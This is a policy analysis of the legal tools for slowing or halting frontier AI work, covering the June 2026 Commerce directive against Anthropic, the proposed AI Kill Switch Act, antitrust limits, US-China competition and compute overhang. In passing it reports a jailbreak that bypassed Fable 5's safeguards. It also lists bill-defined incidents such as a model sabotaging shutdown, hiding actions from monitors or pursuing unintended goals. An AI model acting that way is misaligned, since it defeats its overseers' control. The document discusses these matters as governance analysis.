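The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government power over training. It allows the president to make companies fill defence orders before any others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the government ordered the imaginary lab to use 40,000 of its chips for cyber defence, the lab would have to take them from other work. But it might take many of them from the work it does for customers instead of from its training run. The government would also have to pay about $1.9 million a day just to cover the cost of running the 40,000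 chips.

An order to leave chips idle, or to use no more than 5% of them for capability research, would stretch the meaning of "allocate", because Congress wrote the act mainly to get things made. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Courts might require still clearer wording, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

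The act's power to collect information has a firmer legal basis. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this requirement as the first working example of a compute threshold.

Export-control law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or that a company releases to foreign nationals inside it. It doesn't let officials forbid a company to train a model with American staff on American chips. It could still slow research by cutting off foreign employees from the models they work on. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that such a rule might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them at the major labs.

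The government can also write conditions into its contracts. A condition on research computing would bind only a lab that accepted it, and a lab with tens of billions of dollars in commercial revenue could decline. Conditions on publicly funded compute would have even less effect on frontier labs, which mostly use private data centres. Such a condition would work better in a lease of federal land for a data centre, since a lab can't easily move the building.

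In the EU, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Before asking a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so an order to stop a training run would be hard to defend. The Commission could reply that, under its 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run. That argument is stronger for a model the provider plans to sell in Europe than for one it will only use internally outside Europe.

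| Power | Who uses it | Does it reach training? | Does it reach release or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | US president | Possibly, by redirecting chips to defence orders | Only indirectly |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Only by excluding foreign staff | Yes, but lawyers dispute whether online access counts |
| Conditions on contracts, leases and public compute | The agency concerned | Only if the lab accepts them | Mainly the government's own use |
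| EU AI Act | European Commission | Doubtful | Yes, within the EU |

None of these powers would let officials charge a daily penalty for otherwise lawful training, and a compute charge would need a new tax law. Access to data is simpler to restrict when the government owns the data, because the agency that runs a platform can usually suspend users.

US states have broad powers over companies operating within their borders, but Congress may remove some of them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under a November summary from his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, states would keep laws that protect people more than federal law does.

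### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use, in the second week of June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found what it said was a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards and give Fable the abilities of Mythos.

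At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it cut off everybody. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations don't count lawful US residents as foreign nationals, although press reports described the order as limiting the models to US nationals.

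According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Gizmodo reported that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity concerns.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also allows Commerce to inform an individual company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters, which it does not publish, to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

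Applying these rules to Fable was much less usual. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the directive covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. In a letter, members of Congress also questioned whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

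Commerce's best reply is probably that access might in effect release the technology through distillation, in which a foreign lab puts enough questions to Fable to train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Sanctions law, which the Treasury has used to restrict cloud services to Russia, might not have worked either, because it protects "informational materials" and a model's answers may qualify.

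The directive had a stronger legal basis for employees who handled Anthropic's model weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release technology. Restricting those employees was also the part of the directive most likely to slow research. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some support to the finding that foreign intelligence services were a risk.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through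 a clear statutory process. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right because the government hadn't published its evidence.

On 26 June Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. Commerce withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

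The episode shows that the US government can act within hours when it can send an order to a specific company and has a legal power that seems to roughly fit. Anthropic got almost no notice and could not tell from the letter what to fix. Outside review was slower. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, probably before a judge could examine it fully. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The directive's legality therefore remains largely untested, and Commerce could send another lab a similar letter.

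### Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has used the directive to argue for a purpose-built law. According to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner, he complained that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

The bill would cover an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and a company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the powers through a "Director", whom Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* identifies as the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

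| Step | Who decides or acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Update the definitions of covered companies and systems | The Secretary, by rule | 90 days after enactment, then yearly |
| Find that an incident has occurred | The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Choose a proportionate response | The Secretary | None |
| Carry out the order | The company | As soon as practicable |
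| Verify compliance | CISA | None |
| Reconsider the order | The Secretary | The company asks within 48 hours and gets a decision within five days |
| Review the order in court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The company files within 60 days |

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, that counts as a refusal. A company that defies an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

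The bill text that Lieu published is weaker than the version described in news reports, which would require responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down. The published text requires companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. But the Secretary only has to consider requiring milder steps, which include slowing the model's answers, reducing its compute and switching off a single capability. These steps are for when there is a credible risk of an incident, while the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred.

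Under the bill, incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These don't count if they happen in structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

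It would hardly cover training either. The imaginary lab's run passes $100 million on day 53, but a model still in training has no customers or revenue. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude even a newly released model until the following year. The Secretary could close this gap by changing the definitions.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were far more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. As of late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the year.

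### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

Because there are so few legal powers over training, the labs might try to agree on a slowdown themselves. US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, some agreements are illegal "per se", so courts don't consider their effects. Examples include price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

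If three labs agreed to halve their research computing, a court could easily see this as an agreement to restrict output, since its purpose would be to delay better models. A safety motive probably wouldn't make the agreement legal, because the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a profession couldn't defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

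The existing safe harbour covers joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a genuine joint research project, and companies that notify the government of it owe only actual damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple amount. If customers proved a loss of $1 billion, the labs would owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project, which is the purpose of a pacing agreement. Holland & Knight expects a court to look more favourably on labs that invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

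A government order changes a lab's position under antitrust law because obeying the order is not an agreement with rivals. Official encouragement is not enough to protect companies that agree among themselves. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if federal employees had tacitly approved their scheme. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September would therefore probably not protect them if they also agreed to cut training. They can still lobby together for a law that binds them all.

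The Defense Production Act offers a possible middle way. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A president who thinks national defence depends on building AI faster is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to slow it down.

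### Whether uniform rules prevent favouritism

A government that can restrict AI labs can also use that power to punish one of them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the June export controls directive was another attempt to target the company. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive.

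The evidence on whether the June directive was political is mixed. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, so officials weren't worried only about Anthropic's models. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that took a product away from its customers. Altman also complained, writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

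The AI Futures Project argues that uniform compute rules are harder to abuse than judgements about each lab's risk. Nobody can prove that an assessor was biased in deciding that one lab is too dangerous to continue, whereas if every lab must use 70% of its computing power for customers, an auditor can check the figure. A lab could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but the group thinks investigators would catch this more easily.

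The same rule can affect two labs very differently, though the argument is right about what officials must judge. Suppose two labs have 100,000 chips each, and one uses 35,000 for capability research while the other uses 65,000. Under the group's floors, each may use only 5,000 for capability research. If research pace follows the square root of compute, and ignoring any help from safety research, the first lab slows to 38% of its old pace and the second to 28%. An official who wanted to hurt the second lab could favour this rule for that reason, or could choose a starting date just before that lab's largest training run ends. Lawmakers can also set a threshold that only one company exceeds.

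Officials still have to use judgement when they apply the rule. They must decide which research counts as safety work, which results a lab may keep secret and which lab to audit first. Daily penalties have the same weakness, because prosecutors could choose to pursue only one lab under a law that applies equally to all of them.

Uniform rules also can't replace orders aimed at a single lab. If one company loses control of a model, officials need to stop that company, and restricting its rivals would do little good. Uniform rules make sense for controlling the general pace of development, with individual orders kept for emergencies. Compute may also work better as a first filter than as the whole rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. But that scrutiny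 depends on the kind of judgement that the AI Futures Project distrusts.

### Regulatory capture and established companies

Critics of AI regulation also worry that the largest labs will shape the rules to suit themselves. Thierer warns that companies may meet a government standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for the United States' lack of a commercial drone industry.

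Supporters reply that high thresholds spare small developers. The Lieu bill's revenue test would exempt almost every start-up, and an absolute compute cap restricts the largest labs first. This is a good answer for companies that never intend to reach the frontier, but it is less convincing for a new lab that does. A lab without a released model has no customers, so it can't use 70% of its chips to serve them. To use 5,000 chips for capability research under the floors, it would need 100,000 chips and enough customers to occupy 70,000 of them. A regulator could let newcomers use a fixed number of research chips before the floors apply, although an established lab might then try to move research into a supposedly independent start-up.

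Auditors can also become too close to the companies they inspect. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, a mixed precedent. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Rotating auditors between labs and paying them from public funds would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked at a lab or hope to.

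### Triggers, appeals, expiry dates and restored access

A law could avoid much of June's confusion by stating in advance what will trigger an order. The trigger could be a number of operations or a test score for training, and a specified kind of incident for a released model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the government's power to block a model's release to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests that even under present law, Commerce could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Officials can't foresee every danger, so they will need some room to act in unexpected cases, but they should then have to give the company written reasons and publish a version with the secrets removed.

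In an emergency, an appeal has to come after the order. US federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it can last no more than 14 days at first. The June directive lasted 18 days, and no judge had approved it. Lieu's bill provides a fast first appeal, but the appeal goes to the same official who gave the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A stronger version would leave the order in force and require an independent judge to hear the case within two weeks.

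If an order has an expiry date, officials must justify it again to extend it, and the company doesn't have to prove that it should end. MIRI's draft treaty sets a 30-day limit on emergency changes to its thresholds. But if officials can't renew an order that short, a lab may wait for it to expire and lose only a month. Officials should be able to renew an order as often as necessary, provided they show each time that the danger remains.

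The order should also say what the company must do to get its model or chips back, and who will check. Anthropic regained its models after making promises that covered future releases, though the dispute was about a jailbreak in one existing model. An official who can withhold a product until the company agrees to wider terms has a lot of bargaining power, and fixing the condition at the start would reduce it. Lieu's text has no expiry date or condition for restoring access. Such a condition is fairly easy to write for a jailbreak, which testers can try again after the repair. It is much harder to write for a model that has escaped its developers' control, because there is no agreed test of whether it is safe to switch back on. The order could at least name who will decide and set a deadline for the decision.

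## Foreign competitors and the end of a pause

A US order to stop training does not directly bind a lab in Beijing. The main objection to slowing AI is that labs beyond a government's reach would carry on, overtake the restricted ones, and leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed down.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Amodei's version of this argument is harder to answer because he wants AI to slow down. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead authoritarian regimes, and that if they slow down by more, unrestricted projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This allows for a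 short pause but not a long one, so much depends on how large the lead is and how quickly it would shrink.

### Which labs a US restriction can reach

The US government can't forbid Chinese labs to train models, but it can make chips harder for them to get. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute from data centres abroad, and about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s.

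For every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects China's frontier compute to be delayed a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. But the rule exempts chips used only for recommending content and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and smugglers have found ways around earlier controls.

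US curbs on overseas computing are showing early signs of an effect. Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese lab Zhipu has missed the expected November date for its next flagship model. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, releases a major model about every six months, and a person familiar with its operations said the interval could grow to more than a year if the lab lost all its overseas computing.

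### Whether labs, money and people would move abroad

A restriction could also lead labs to leave the countries that can now regulate them. Moving training abroad is probably the easiest move to prevent, because a law can apply to a US company wherever its chips are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a broader solution: countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has at least six manufacturers. Without such an agreement, a lab could look for space in Asia, where, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the new US rule has left data centres with spare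 capacity.

Even a small shift of American investment abroad could help foreign competitors. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. If a tenth of the American spending went abroad, it would exceed Alibaba's three-year plan. US chip controls would keep much of that money out of China, but labs in Europe or the Gulf might benefit.

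Countries find it harder to keep researchers than chips. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States had fallen to a very low level even before any pause. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. A lab allowed to use only 5% of its chips for capability research would have less to offer them.

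But researchers also need computing power. A Shanghai investor quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* worries that Chinese engineers will leave if they can't get chips. There seems to be no good evidence on how many people would leave the United States during a pause.

### How far behind Chinese labs are

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. In July 2026, NDTV reported an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

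The tests may account for some of this apparent catching up. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs are training for the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The gap may have recently begun to widen. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months as the new chip rule and US labs' defences against copying take effect.

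Release dates also complicate estimates of the American lead, because American labs often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason in its December 2026 analysis of what a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI.

### How much Chinese labs rely on American progress

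The current gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show what would happen if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that Chinese capabilities come partly from domestic chips, talent and data and partly from American sources, and that the American part would grow more slowly during a pause.

ChinaTalk estimates how much Chinese labs gain from following American work by comparing their actual lag with the lag their computing power would predict. It relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which found that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. Given how capabilities have grown with compute, that should put the US labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes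 that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely.

The 13-month figure roughly matches the growth rates quoted earlier. If compute quadruples every year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a 16-fold difference takes just over 13 months to cover. The 6.5-month figure is less certain, because IFP had little evidence beyond experiments such as DeepSeek's. The researcher Saif Khan similarly estimates, in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

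Chinese labs follow American ones partly by copying their models, so they would have nothing better to copy if US labs stopped producing better models. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Training on a stronger model's output can improve a weaker one. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, training a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

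Methods spread too, as researchers talk, change jobs, or work out from public information how a rival did something. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Chinese labs can also wait for the price of reinforcement learning tasks to fall. According to ChinaTalk, American labs pay a premium for new tasks, which the sellers often offer much more cheaply a few months later. And spies may steal model weights or research secrets, which would be worth less if the latest American models were a year old.

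Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its design, not distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his remarks translated in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, is that copying could at best keep closing the gap, and it would be difficult to truly surpass the original. His reasoning supports the idea that followers struggle to overtake leaders, but the ban also suggests that at least one large Chinese company doesn't intend to remain a follower.

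US labs are trying to stop distillation as well. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning works less well for programming, because the code it writes and most of the actions it takes remain visible. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but a US slowdown would do less to slow Chinese labs.

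### How long the United States could slow down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. Given a US lead of about six months, this implies that Chinese labs would slow to roughly half their present pace. The table shows how the time until Chinese labs catch up depends on each country's pace, expressed as a share of its present speed, assuming a lead of 6.5 months. The second row uses the initial pace under the AI Futures Project's compute floors in Gan's main scenario.

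| | China keeps its present pace | China slows to 70% | China slows to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labs halt | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| US labs slow to 45% | 12 months | 26 months | Almost 11 years |

A US pause might not slow Chinese labs much at first, because they could still learn from existing American models until they reached today's American level. The pause would slow them more once they caught up and had no better models to learn from. A year is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how long they would take to catch up, unless US labs also make their existing models harder to copy. If US labs prevented copying completely, their lead should be closer to 13 months, and Chinese labs would take about that long to close it on their own.

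ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each step up in capability requires several times more compute than the last. Halving American research compute would reduce the advantage from 16-fold to eightfold, and on IFP's scale the 13-month lead from compute would shrink to about ten months. A tenfold cut, from 50% of a lab's chips to 5%, would leave only a 1.6-fold advantage, or about two months, if Chinese labs changed nothing. ChinaTalk's conclusion seems much more likely to hold for moderate limits than for limits as strict as the AI Futures Project's floor.

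Its analysis also covers a milder policy, in which US labs keep developing models but delay each release by another six months. Chinese labs would have to copy models that were six months older. Publicly available American models might lose some of their lead, but the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, would probably stay the same or grow. The delay would allow more time for safety tests but wouldn't slow the development of capabilities.

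The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown doesn't have to last until China catches up. The government could watch Chinese progress and let American labs speed up again if they were about to lose the lead. China might also decide to slow down for its own safety. But Chinese companies have strong reasons to continue. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, even if the US promises to slow down.

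Qian raises a different problem with waiting for a comfortable lead. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. If people want a larger lead each time it grows, Amodei's condition will never be met. A law could avoid this by setting the required lead in advance, for example by allowing a slowdown while the measured gap stays above four months.

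### Whether being overtaken would be more dangerous

The last step of the objection depends on the kind of danger. If the main fear is that an authoritarian government will use advanced AI to dominate other countries or its own people, a Chinese lead is clearly worse than an American one. Anthropic also wants democracies to build a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a "neck-and-neck" race, which it considers destabilising.

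If the main fear is that developers will lose control of their models, their caution matters more than their nationality. A Chinese lab that overtook American labs during a US pause might be less careful, but an American lab racing to stay ahead could also lose control. Racing doesn't guarantee a lead either. The AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from able to stop a hostile state from stealing their models, so China might get any superhuman AI soon after they built it. If US labs used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

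A long pause is harder to defend than a short one. China is trying to make its own advanced chips, although only a fifth of the output from the memory maker CXMT's latest production line is usable. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the United States has the advantage if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in the next few years, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if this doesn't happen until the 2030s. A US pause of several years could push it into the 2030s. For a pause of that length, Amodei's objection seems right, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

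### Compute overhang

A pause could end badly even if every country joined it. Companies might keep buying chips to serve their customers, then switch those chips to training as soon as the restriction ended. Researchers call this accumulated computing power a compute overhang, and the AI Futures Project compares it to "dry tinder".

Suppose a restriction lasts two years and a lab's compute doubles every six months. The stock doubles four times, so the lab ends up with

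2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

times as much. The imaginary lab, which had been using 40,000 chips for its training run, could now use 640,000. In the same 100 days, it could complete a run of 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10²⁶. If better algorithms had also made training three times as efficient each year, the run would be worth 144 times as much as the original. If the restriction had halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would still be worth 48 times as much.

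Without the pause, the lab could also have attempted a run of this size by then, but it would first have trained models with two, four and eight times the compute of the original, and people would have had time to find out what was wrong with each one. After the pause, the lab could skip these models or use its larger stock of chips to train all three in about 88 days.

A regulator could prevent the jump by raising the limit gradually. If the limit started at its old level and doubled every three months, while the lab's stock of chips kept doubling every six, the limit would take two years to catch up. New models would still get bigger twice as fast as before the pause. Doubling the limit every six months would keep the old speed and make the two-year delay permanent. Gradual release works only while somebody has the power to enforce it. If a treaty collapses or a new government repeals the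 law, the lab can use all its chips at once.

Limiting chip production works even if the restriction ends suddenly. If the limit made a lab's compute double every year instead of every six months, it would grow fourfold in two years instead of 16-fold. Inference-only chips would let companies serve more customers without adding much training compute. But algorithms would keep improving, and a country that limited its own production while its rivals built freely would be weaker when the pause ended.

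*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The idea resembles nuclear deterrence. If the agreement broke down, the countries would lose their chips, so none could gain by leaving it and racing ahead. To cancel two years of growth, they would have to destroy 15 of every 16 chips. Destroying half would set them back only six months. Customers would also lose most of their AI services, and a false alarm could cause an enormous loss for nothing. Each country would also have to be sure that the others had no hidden chips.

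Gradual release is the cheapest of the three remedies if a government stays in control, and limits on production give some protection if it doesn't. Mutual destruction makes sense only when rivals have an agreement that could collapse. The AI Futures Project considers it less important for a domestic slowdown. After a year-long slowdown, the stock of computing power would have grown only fourfold, and the same government could still restrict its use.

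### When a delay lowers total risk

Gan's model divides danger into "state risk", which accumulates each month that capable models are in use, and "step risk", which comes with each gain in capability. Waiting adds state risk but doesn't remove any of the steps still to come, so a delay lowers total risk only if people use the time to make later models safer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A lab has four more advances to make, each taking six months, and the danger ends after the last one. Keeping models in use adds 0.01 a month to the total risk H, and each advance adds 0.10. At full speed, H is

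24 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.64

The formula Gan uses gives a 47% probability of catastrophe for this case. The table shows what happens if the lab pauses for a year before the first advance.

| What happens during the pause | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay in use and nobody makes them safer | 0.76 | 53% |
| The lab withdraws its models and nobody makes them safer | 0.64 | 47%, but a year later |
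| Models stay in use and safety work halves all later risk | 0.44 | 36% |

In the second case, the pause only postpones the danger. In the third, the year adds 0.12 to the total risk and safety work removes 0.32. The pause lowers the total risk as long as safety work cuts later risk by more than 19%. If a lab's models were more dangerous to keep in use, safety work would have to cut later risk by more than that, unless the lab withdrew them.

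Gan cites a 2026 paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. It shows that faster development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe. For AI, this argument is strongest if widely available models are already dangerous and stronger ones would help defend against them.

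An overhang could undo the gain from a pause. Suppose in the third case the lab uses its extra chips to rush through all four advances in six months. State risk falls because the dangerous period is shorter, but researchers have little time to study one model before training the next. If this raises the risk of each advance from 0.05 to more than about 0.12, total risk is higher than without the pause.

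The probability also returns to 53% if a foreign competitor overtakes the lab during the pause and makes the four advances without using the new safety work. Gan's model represents this threat crudely, by capping the delay to any advance at 12 months. Sharing the results of safety research would help, because a rival that pulled ahead could then use them. Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, US labs would share their safety work, but foreign labs would also get any capability improvements that came with it.
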